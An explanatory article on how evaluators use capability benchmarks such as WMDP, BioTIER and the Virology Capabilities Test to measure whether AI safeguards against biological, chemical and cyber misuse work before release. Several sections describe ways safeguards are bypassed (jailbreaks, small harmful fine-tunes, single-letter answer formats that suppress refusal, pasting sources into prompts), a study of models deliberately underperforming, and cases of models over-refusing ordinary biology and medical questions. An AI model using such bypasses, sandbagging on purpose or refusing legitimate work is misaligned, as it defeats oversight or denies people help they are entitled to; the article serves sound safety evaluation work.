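# Using capability benchmarks to test whether AI safeguards work before release

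## What is being tested, and why before release?

A safeguard is any measure developers take to stop an AI model from giving dangerous help, especially with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test these safeguards before a model is released. Much of the testing relies on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, with scoring rules, that measure what a model can do.

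The models are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model consists of its weights (or parameters), many billions of numbers that a training program adjusts step by step as it processes an enormous body of text. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand, so developers can't open the file and delete a passage on pathogens. They have to deal with dangerous knowledge indirectly, and they mostly have to try the model out to learn whether they have succeeded.

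### Dual-use capability, and how much of it there is

Dual-use capability is knowledge or skill that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. A locksmith who lets a family back into its own house, for example, uses the same skill as a burglar. Such knowledge is common in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the same information can be used to make a bioweapon, an antidote or a vaccine.

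A safeguard has to block some topics within a subject and allow others, and people disagree about which. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes one attempt to sort them. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, had experts write 542 prompts and divide them into three tiers. The top tier holds a narrow band of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier holds risky topics that verified researchers should be able to reach, and the bottom tier holds ordinary biology, some of it close to the boundary, that everyone should benefit from. The middle tier is difficult to handle because the right response depends on who is asking, which a model usually has no way to determine.

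BioTIER measures what a model refuses, while capability benchmarks measure what it can do. The leading models now do very well on capability benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of difficult questions drawn from virology research and laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored about 61% on it, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the calculation, so the score reflects the model's ability and is little indication of how much help a member of the public would get.

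OpenAI grades its models under a Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook that ties levels of capability to safeguards. A model reaches the level called High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 while conceding that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. Critical is the level above. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

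- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at that level. Six months earlier, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had presented OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the ratings from the newest card, which are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

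The company graded its own products in these tests, so an outside result is stronger evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network for hacking tests and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

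The institute tested versions without the public product's cyber safeguards, so those safeguards are most of what keeps an ordinary subscriber from getting the performance it recorded. Evaluators call a model without safeguards, which answers every request as well as it can, a pre-mitigation or helpful-only model. The post-mitigation model is the model or whole system that users will get, with its safeguards in place.

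### Where safeguards act

The AI industry usually calls a safeguard a "mitigation." The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts mitigations into five families in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025): capability limitation, behavioral alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem. For testing, it helps to regroup these by where each one acts.

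Some safeguards act on the training data. In data filtering, developers remove hazardous material before the model learns from it, using keyword lists or classifiers (programs, often small models themselves, that sort text into categories). Dual use complicates filtering too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that papers on pathogens also help a model assist with vaccines, and that a model may still piece together a dangerous answer from harmless parts.

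Other safeguards act on the trained model. Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, either by having it imitate good refusals or by rewarding responses that people or other AI systems prefer. The Forum classifies unlearning as capability limitation and refusal training as behavioral alignment, although both change the model's weights.

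The other safeguards are added around the model. A prompt filter is a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and an output filter does the same for dangerous answers. Some developers add probes, which are classifiers that use very little compute and read the model's internal activity while it writes a response. Account controls limit who may use the model and how much. For example, a developer can verify a customer's identity, open riskier functions only to approved laboratories, or close an account. Ecosystem safeguards are even further removed from the model. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would make a model's help less useful to an attacker, but benchmarks run on the model can't measure by how much.

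In 2025 the Forum described unlearning as exploratory and wrote that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably. The releases of late 2026 seem to follow the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two Anthropic products built on one underlying model. Fable 5.2, the broadly available one, has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers the blocked requests. Organizations that want Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, can apply through a verification program. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous Fable, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims need testing, and the drop in blocks is much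 easier to check than the robustness of the safeguards.

### Removing a capability, or blocking access to it

Fable and Mythos show that a model can withhold an ability it still has. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 are another example. Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development, is available only to organizations that OpenAI approves. It has the same weights as Astra, with no further training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). They differ in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which gave no credit for refusals, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

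These are OpenAI's own figures, but it is fairly safe to infer that the extra fifteen points do not come from extra knowledge, because the weights are identical. OpenAI uses the same reasoning when it grades the model. It also computes a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. Rosalind scored 85.0% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as an indication of High capability.

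Some safeguards, such as data filtering and unlearning, aim to remove the capability, so that an attacker who gets past every other defense still can't use it. Others, such as refusal training, filters and account controls, leave the capability in place and aim to block access to it. A low raw benchmark score doesn't show whether the model lacks the capability or is refusing to answer, so the two kinds of safeguard need different tests.

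If a developer claims to have removed a capability, the tester tries to bring it back. They may ask in other ways, supply the missing facts along with the question, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on a modest set of examples. The tester then measures how much of the capability returned and what resources that took. This is worth testing because the Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on small datasets may restore unlearned capabilities, and that anyone who adds the relevant knowledge to the prompt can get around both filtering and unlearning.

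If a developer claims only to block access to a capability, everyone agrees that the model has it. The tester looks for ways past the block, including jailbreaks (ways of asking that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), and records how often they work and how much effort they take. It also matters how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks, because a filter that blocks all of biology would pass any security test.

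Only a test can show whether a safeguard removes a capability or just hides it, because where the safeguard acts doesn't settle the question. Refusal training alters the model's weights, but according to the Forum, current safety training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. Unlearning is meant to remove capabilities but may only hide them.

### Who can attack what

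A safeguard also has to be judged against a particular attacker, because different people reach different parts of the system.

| Attacker | What they can do | Safeguards still in their way |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted service | Send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers | All of them |
| Customer who can fine-tune | Also train the hosted model further on examples of their own | Filters and account controls, plus any check on the training examples; refusal training may not survive |
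| Holder of open weights | Run, copy and alter the model on their own machines | Only what the developer built into the weights, for as long as it resists further training |
| Thief of weights | The same as a holder of open weights, with a model that the developer never meant to share | The same, once the thief is past the developer's security |

The second row matters because harmful fine-tuning can undo refusal training with few examples, sometimes just dozens, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer who sells fine-tuning therefore has to screen customers or their training examples, or rely on filters outside the model.

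An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, runs without those filters. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for such models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that takes this into account. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through the company's website or programming interface will not automatically allow it to publish the weights. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with its online service's protections switched off, roughly as a stranger would run them.

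If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model becomes close to an open-weight one. A developer who relies mainly on blocking therefore also relies on computer security. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the restrictions OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A benchmark score for the finished product does not measure these kinds of protections.

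Developers may deliberately relax some safeguards for approved customers, which complicates the first row. Testers have to allow for all of these cases. The Forum reports that many developers give evaluation teams at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, sometimes including the model weights.

### Why the tests come before release

Testing before release matters for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall or repair a copy once someone has downloaded it. If the safeguard turns out to be weak a month later, that weakness remains in every downloaded copy.

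Safeguard failures are easier to fix in a hosted service, because the developer can add a filter or close an account overnight. But someone has to discover the failure first, and after release that may well be the person exploiting it. Some people would exploit such a failure. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

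SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that testing before release can reveal a safeguard failure. The team received access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the launch, and tested the same underlying model with its biological safeguards fully on, partly off and fully off. One benchmark measures whether a model can help someone get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. With all safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the outer filters off, earlier OpenAI models had still refused every request because their refusal training held, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra tested this way refused only 2.1%.

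SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused everything. Testing only the finished product would have missed the fault because the filters masked it. The fault would still have mattered if someone jailbroke the filters, and for approved customers, for whom OpenAI switches them off. The Forum similarly argues for testing safeguards separately to find the weak component and together to see how the system will behave in use.

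Pre-launch results for hosted models go out of date because the developer can change the safeguards at any time. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same BioTIER prompts on different days, and it now repeats the benchmark regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores stayed steady, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

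## How do you measure what a safeguard takes away?

SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra by giving the same model the same requests with its safeguards on, partly off and fully off. Most measurements of a safeguard use a version of this comparison. An evaluator gives the same test to the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models and treats the difference in scores as the safeguard's effect. Calculating that difference is easier than making sure that nothing else changed between the two runs or working out why the model failed a question.

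### The before-and-after experiment

In full, the experiment goes like this:

1. Choose two sets of questions. The forget set holds questions that the safeguard should make the model fail, and the retain set holds questions that it should leave unharmed. A good retain set includes boundary questions (safe expert questions that lie close to the hazardous ones), where a clumsy safeguard is most likely to do damage.
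2. Run both sets on the pre-mitigation model.
3. Run both sets on the post-mitigation model, with the same wording, tools, number of attempts and elicitation. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out the best performance a model can give.
4. Compare the scores. A good safeguard lowers the forget-set score a lot and the retain-set score hardly at all.
5. Where possible, run the same questions on a reference model that never saw the hazardous data.

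Any one of these measurements can mislead on its own. A forget-set score of 30% with the safeguard in place is evidence that the safeguard works only if the model scored higher without it. A high score without the safeguard shows that there is something to protect, but not whether the protection works. Comparing the two scores shows how much the safeguard lowered performance on the forget set, but a developer could get the same drop by damaging the model's knowledge of chemistry as a whole, which would show up as a lower score on the retain set.

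The reference model matters most for unlearning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes the aim of unlearning as a model that behaves on the chosen data as if it had never trained on them, and still performs well on everything else. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) calls the ideal comparison the retain model, which a developer would train from scratch on everything except the material to be forgotten. The retain model can score above chance. If it knows ordinary chemistry, it can rule out some wrong options, and it might get 35% on a test where blind guessing gets 25%. An unlearned model that also got 35% would then have lost everything it gained from the hazardous data, but a tester who expected 25% would wrongly report that some of that knowledge remained.

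Almost nobody can afford to train a large model twice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern models. Researchers use substitute models instead. *FIT to Forget* (2026) derives two from synthetic forget and retain data, because the original training data was unavailable. One represents the model before unlearning, and the other serves as the retain model. The comparison is clean, but knowledge a model gained in a short round of extra training may be easier to remove than knowledge it gained throughout its original training.

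Matching the elicitation is also difficult. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested unlearned models on several paraphrases of each forget-set question, and also with retain-set examples placed before the question. It counted a question as known if the model answered any version correctly. Compared with this method, the usual single wording underestimated forget-set accuracy by up to 43%, with the largest gap for an unlearning method called RMU. A fair test gives the pre-mitigation model the same extra tries, since they would raise any model's score.

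Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks in analyzing pathogen genomes. OpenAI's models refused 27–29% of the tasks in one harness and only 8–9% of the same tasks in another. LatchBio, where several of these researchers work, later found a bigger gap for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a different benchmark, with refusal rates of 49.3% in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, had earlier refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. A tester therefore can't correct for the harness with a fixed adjustment and has to use the same harness for both runs.

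### Calculating the residual capability

On a multiple-choice test, even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. Residual capability, the share of the above-chance score that survives the safeguard, allows for this:

residual capability = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

Suppose each question on a test has four options, so guessing at random would score about 25%. The model scores 70% before the safeguard and 30% after it. The residual is (30 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 5/45, which is about 11%. Dividing the raw scores, 30 by 70, would give 43% and make the safeguard look much weaker than it is.

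The subtraction works when a model can answer some of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If it can answer 240 questions and picks at random on the other 160, it gets about 40 of those right by luck, for a total of 280, or 70% of the test. If it can answer only 27 and picks at random on 373, it gets about 93 right by luck, for a total of 120, or 30%. The 27 questions it can still answer are 11% of the original 240. Real models don't pick this randomly, so a tester who has a reference model can use its score in the formula in place of chance.

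With 400 questions, a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400)). The underlying score could plausibly be anywhere from 25.5% to 34.5%, and the residual anywhere from roughly 1% to 21%. The safeguard could therefore have removed almost all of the capability or left a fifth of it. Sampling error in the 70% adds very little to this range. To halve the margin of error, the tester needs four times as many questions.

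The formula is also unreliable when the pre-mitigation model performed poorly. If that model scored 28%, the denominator is only three points and the residual is mostly noise.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that a model scored 64.4% on a set of hazardous biology questions before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after, a residual of about 12% by the formula. Further training on five samples from the retain set raised the score back to 62.4%, a residual of 95%. A residual therefore holds only for the conditions of the test, and the share of the test score that remains isn't necessarily the share of the danger.

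### Scores below chance

If the safeguarded model in the invented example scored 15%, the formula would give −22%, as if the safeguard had removed more knowledge than the model had. But such a low score suggests that the knowledge is still there. A model that was only guessing would get about 100 of the 400 questions right, and it would get 60 or fewer less than once in 100,000 attempts. To score that low, the model has to recognize the right answers in some way and avoid them.

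*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this reasoning comes from psychology. Clinicians use forced-choice tests to catch people who fake an impairment, since someone who does worse than chance must know which answers to avoid. A score below chance is strong evidence of faking, but most fakers never score that low.

Cacioli tested whether the method would catch language models that underperform deliberately. He told three small models to do so on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. Accuracy did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mainly by favoring certain positions on the list, and chose option E or F 58% of the time. The other two were able to avoid right answers, however. When told to pick the least likely answer, they scored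 2–3% in some subjects.

These are small models following an explicit instruction, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a score at chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and Cacioli sensibly proposes that testers also look for shifts in which answer letters it chooses. A score below chance isn't conclusive either, because it can result from quirks in the answer options or in how the software reads the reply.

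### Why refusals need their own count

A model can also fall below chance by refusing. If the scoring program counts every refusal as a wrong answer, a model that refuses half of the 400 questions and guesses at the rest scores 12.5%.

Refusals can even produce the same score as forgetting. Suppose the safeguarded model gets 120 questions right and 60 wrong, and refuses the other 220. Its raw score is 30%, so its residual capability is still 11%. But it was right on two-thirds of the questions it answered, compared with 70% before the safeguard. Unless the refused questions happened to be the ones it didn't know, it has lost almost none of its capability, and anyone who gets past the refusals will have nearly all of it.

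Refusals can lower a benchmark score substantially. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Fable on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 scored 79.7%, while three older models scored 94–96%. It refused 17.4% of the questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 99.4% of the cases, leaving only six answers to score.

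Leaving refusals out of the score creates a different problem, because the model is then scored on a smaller and possibly easier test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a DNA-design task, but the model refused at least half of the samples, and the paper marks the result as low-confidence. Bhasin and colleagues point out that a model could raise its score by declining the tasks it is most likely to fail, though they saw no sign of this in the models they tested. To guard against it, they suggest pairing the benchmark with a separate test of refusals. They also report the correct, incorrect and refused shares of all attempts, so readers can calculate the score with or without refusals.

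*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measures capability and caution on the same benchmark. The providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the agents, which shows that filters can interfere with a test.

Products like Fable need a fourth count, for blocked questions that the weaker fallback model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch, the evaluator Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% with the fallback model's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable's own ability, but the first is the right one for measuring what a user can get from the product, because dangerous help is just as dangerous when it comes from the fallback model.

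These counts also need a date, because safeguards can change after launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

### The argument for publishing both results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, makes the main argument for disclosing test results from both before and after safeguards are added. In the paper's scheme, the pre-mitigation test shows whether the model has dangerous capabilities, and the post-mitigation test shows whether it refuses dangerous requests. The two results can combine in four ways, and each combination calls for a different decision.

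| | Consistently refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous capabilities** | Probably safe as a hosted service and even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs stronger safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Has dangerous capabilities** | May be safe as a hosted service with restrictions; the developer must guard the weights and should not offer fine-tuning without highly reliable safeguards | Not ready for any kind of release |

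To place a model in the table, a reader needs its capability score to find the row and its refusal rate to find the column.

Bowen and colleagues tested the scheme on four models from 2024, so their numbers are out of date. They measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To measure refusal, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

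| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with 39 dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six answers, and the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about ±16 points. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the other three, but the sample is too small to rank those three against each other.

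The release decision depends on how much capability is too much. If 60% accuracy is unacceptable, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe as a hosted service if OpenAI protects its weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models pass, and GPT-4o's compliance is a warning about its successors. Bowen and colleagues use both thresholds as illustrations and don't defend either.

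Models still differ widely in what they refuse. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 frontier models on prompts they should refuse, and their scores against the benchmark's standard spanned more than 90 percentage points. A few models scored nearly perfectly, but most gave substantive answers to some of the dangerous questions.

### Multiple-choice questions and refusal

An obvious weakness of the case study is that Bowen and colleagues estimated what the four models could do without safeguards by testing them with safeguards, because companies rarely let outsiders use their pre-mitigation models. The researchers justified this by observing that the models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, which made the scores a lower bound on the models' true capability.

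They checked the shortcut on open-weight Llama models, where they could remove the refusal training by fine-tuning on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of the open-ended chemistry requests fell from 80% to 8%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 54% to 52%. This is decent evidence that refusal training has little effect on multiple-choice scores. But it comes from one family of models, and a brief fine-tune may not bring out everything that a developer's own helpful-only version could do.

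Bowen and colleagues think models answer these questions because the benchmark's designers kept them benign enough not to set off safeguards. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that this can't be the whole explanation. They gave two models with 8 billion parameters the same WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B almost always answered in multiple-choice form, even on questions it usually refused in open-ended form, and it got those questions right about as often as the ones it never refused.

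The instruction to reply with a single letter turned out to be the cause. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, showing the answer options without this instruction gave about a 50% probability that its reply would begin like a refusal. Adding the instruction lowered that probability to about 5%. It is not known whether larger models behave the same way.

Multiple-choice tests therefore barely detect refusal training. The safeguarded Llama-3.1-8B keeps all of its capability by the residual-capability formula, although it refuses four out of five open-ended dangerous requests. A multiple-choice test is useful for checking whether a safeguard removed knowledge, but testers need open-ended requests to check whether it blocks access. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend running both.

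The shortcut has also become less reliable. Fable 5 refused more than a sixth of the multiple-choice questions on MedQA, a benchmark of exam questions for doctors. Its safeguards include separate classifiers that screen the prompt, and an instruction to answer with only a letter may not affect them, even if it stops the model itself from refusing. Okonkwo and colleagues found signs of this on another medical benchmark, where 87% of the refusals contained no text, as expected if a filter blocked the prompt before the model started to write. An outsider who takes such a product's raw score as a measure of the underlying model could be badly wrong.

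### Is one good argument enough?

Some people think it is unnecessary to test a model both with and without its safeguards. They argue that an evaluation is meant to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and that one sound argument is enough. A developer can show either that the model is unable to help with anything dangerous, so its refusals don't matter, or that the safeguarded model reliably refuses to, so its hidden capability doesn't matter.

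Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide strategy. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the developer's safeguards will be ready when a later model is dangerous. Capability tests on a model that refuses everything help people plan for when someone gets past the refusals or steals the weights.

This reply is more convincing about planning than about release. If a model truly can't help, its refusal rate has little bearing on whether that model is safe to release, and they more or less concede this in the top right cell of their own table. The argument from refusal is shakier, because testers can only try the jailbreaks they know of, so a good result is only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. But OpenAI now has to rely on that argument, because the ratings of its newest models mean it can't claim they are unable to help. Their safety depends on the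 safeguards, and without a pre-mitigation score outsiders can't judge how much harm a failure would allow.

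## Does a lower benchmark score mean less danger?

Outsiders can use a pre-mitigation score to judge how much harm a failed safeguard would allow, but only if the benchmark measures something that matters for harm. Testers call this validity, meaning how well a score reflects what people think it reflects.

A benchmark's validity is harder to establish for a safeguard than for a new model. Across ordinary models, scores on biology questions tend to rise along with most other abilities, so even a crude quiz can rank them. A safeguard breaks that link because it is meant to lower some scores and leave the rest alone. A model with a safeguard may therefore fail the quiz but still be able to help an attacker. A lower score means less danger only if the questions draw on something an attacker needs from the model, and if the safeguard lowered the score by removing it.

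### What WMDP measures

Researchers who study how to remove hazardous knowledge from AI models widely use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for more than $200,000, or about $55 each, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

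The writers began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to complete. In biology, the steps are choosing an agent, designing it, building it, testing it and releasing it. In cybersecurity, they range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. The questions cover what an attacker might need to know at these steps.

WMDP avoids the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of such questions and answers would itself help attackers. Its questions instead cover proxies, meaning knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues describe three levels of hazard, with general biology, which a model should keep, at the bottom and instructions for a weapon at the top. WMDP covers the middle level, which includes expert virology. Li and colleagues hope that a model without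 this knowledge can't supply the instructions either. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't claim that a high score makes a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, they also tested a small model, Zephyr-7B, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

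This is decent evidence that unlearning the proxies also affects more sensitive knowledge. But it comes from one small model and one unlearning method. With 122 questions, the margin of error is about ±8 points for scores near 30%. The same writing process produced the withheld and public questions, so the check can't detect abilities that such questions don't test.

An average also doesn't show which steps of an attack the model can still help with. Of the 1,987 cyber questions, 1,242 are about finding flaws and building exploits, and only 20 are about reconnaissance. If a safeguard made a model fail every reconnaissance question, the cyber score would fall by about one percentage point at most, even if the attacker couldn't start without that help. Li and colleagues chose this weighting because building an exploit is often the hardest part of an attack. Still, a tester should report the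 score for each category as well as the average.

### Answers that models can guess

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on filtered data lacked hazardous biology knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw the answer options without the questions scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%.

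Such shortcuts can inflate the residual capability. Suppose a model scores 75% before the safeguard and 46% after, on a test where chance is 25%. The model keeps 21 of its original 50 points above chance, so its residual is 42%. But it could have scored 46% just by choosing long answers, with no hazardous knowledge left.

O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the test. One, the filtered subset, leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps the other 868. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. O'Brien and colleagues' own model, trained on unfiltered data, scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

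The subset is an improvement, but some of the removed questions probably tested knowledge. A model that knows virology can reject a false statement about viruses without seeing the question. Removing these questions makes the test harder as well as less guessable. A different model may still be able to answer some of the remaining 868 using shortcuts.

The other version is a fill-in test, also called a cloze test, with 1,076 questions. It works like this:

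1. The tester gives the model the question without any options.
2. For each of the four answers, the tester calculates how probable the model finds that text as a continuation, adjusted for length so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.
3. The model gets the question right if it assigns the highest probability to the correct answer.

The tester never shows the model the options together, so the model can't compare them. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The main practical drawback is that the tester needs the model's internal probabilities, which an outsider testing a hosted service may not be able to get.

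They also tested whether filtering had merely made their models worse at multiple-choice tests. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points on the 868-question subset. The gap between them remained, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

### How much does the forget corpus teach?

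To make a model unlearn a subject, developers usually need text about it. Li and colleagues supply such texts, known as forget corpora, with WMDP. The biology corpus consists of research papers, including those the question writers used. The cyber corpus contains passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In *SHRED*, a paper on a new unlearning method, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how closely the questions match these texts. They searched the corpus for the words of seven or more characters in each correct answer, excluding common words. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

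Even a match doesn't mean the corpus teaches the answer. Hu and colleagues examined the first five matching cyber questions and found only one real overlap in knowledge. One of the others matched on the word "checksum," but answering it required working out the output of a short program rather than recalling a fact.

From this they estimate that the corpus teaches roughly 10–15% of the cyber questions. The estimate is very weak. One-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, which is below their range. One success in five is also compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, so the corpus could teach almost none of the cyber questions or about a third of them. The search may also have missed answers made up of short words or numbers. Hu and colleagues had a reason to look for a mismatch, since their own method lowered the cyber score by only about 3–5 points.

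The examples are more convincing than the percentage. If a question requires the model to trace a program, a method can lower the score by damaging the model's ability to read code. Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalize from a sample of text to a whole hazardous subject, so they wouldn't expect the corpus to contain every answer. But a large drop on the cyber questions could come from either good generalization or broad damage. A retain set with ordinary programming questions would help distinguish the two.

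The biology questions have nearly the opposite problem, because the corpus includes the papers behind them. An unlearning method may remove what those papers say and leave equally dangerous knowledge from other papers. Testing on the 122 withheld questions doesn't rule this out, since they may well draw on the same papers. A better check would use new questions based on papers the developer hadn't used for unlearning.

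### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is more capable. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. The biology questions already left little room for higher scores, so they don't help much in judging whether a much stronger 2026 model is more dangerous than its predecessor.

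Saturation is less of a problem for the before-and-after experiment. A high starting score helps, because it makes the residual less sensitive to noise. But the abilities that make a new model more dangerous than GPT-4 may be too advanced for WMDP to measure. A safeguard could lower the WMDP score to chance while leaving those abilities largely intact.

Contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so later models may have memorized some of its answers, which would make their scores too high before the safeguard is applied. If the safeguard then made them forget those answers, their scores would drop even if they hadn't lost any useful knowledge.

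O'Brien and colleagues took precautions against contamination when they looked for guessable questions. One of their three models was Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP's release. It scored highest of the three when shown only the answer options, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain why the questions are guessable. This result doesn't show how much contamination affects other models' scores on the full test.

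Keeping questions private prevents most contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from examining them or using them in research. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because the existing tests were private and covered only a few specific risks. A reasonable compromise is to publish most of a benchmark and hold back a matched set, as Li and colleagues did with the 122 sensitive questions.

### Facts, reasoning and practical skill

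A safeguard can remove facts from a model without affecting its ability to use those facts when they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The model gets only the question in the closed-book version, and also gets the abstract in the open-book version. Their filtered models did well on the open-book version. A safeguard that only lowers the closed-book score therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can find the right paper and paste it into the prompt.

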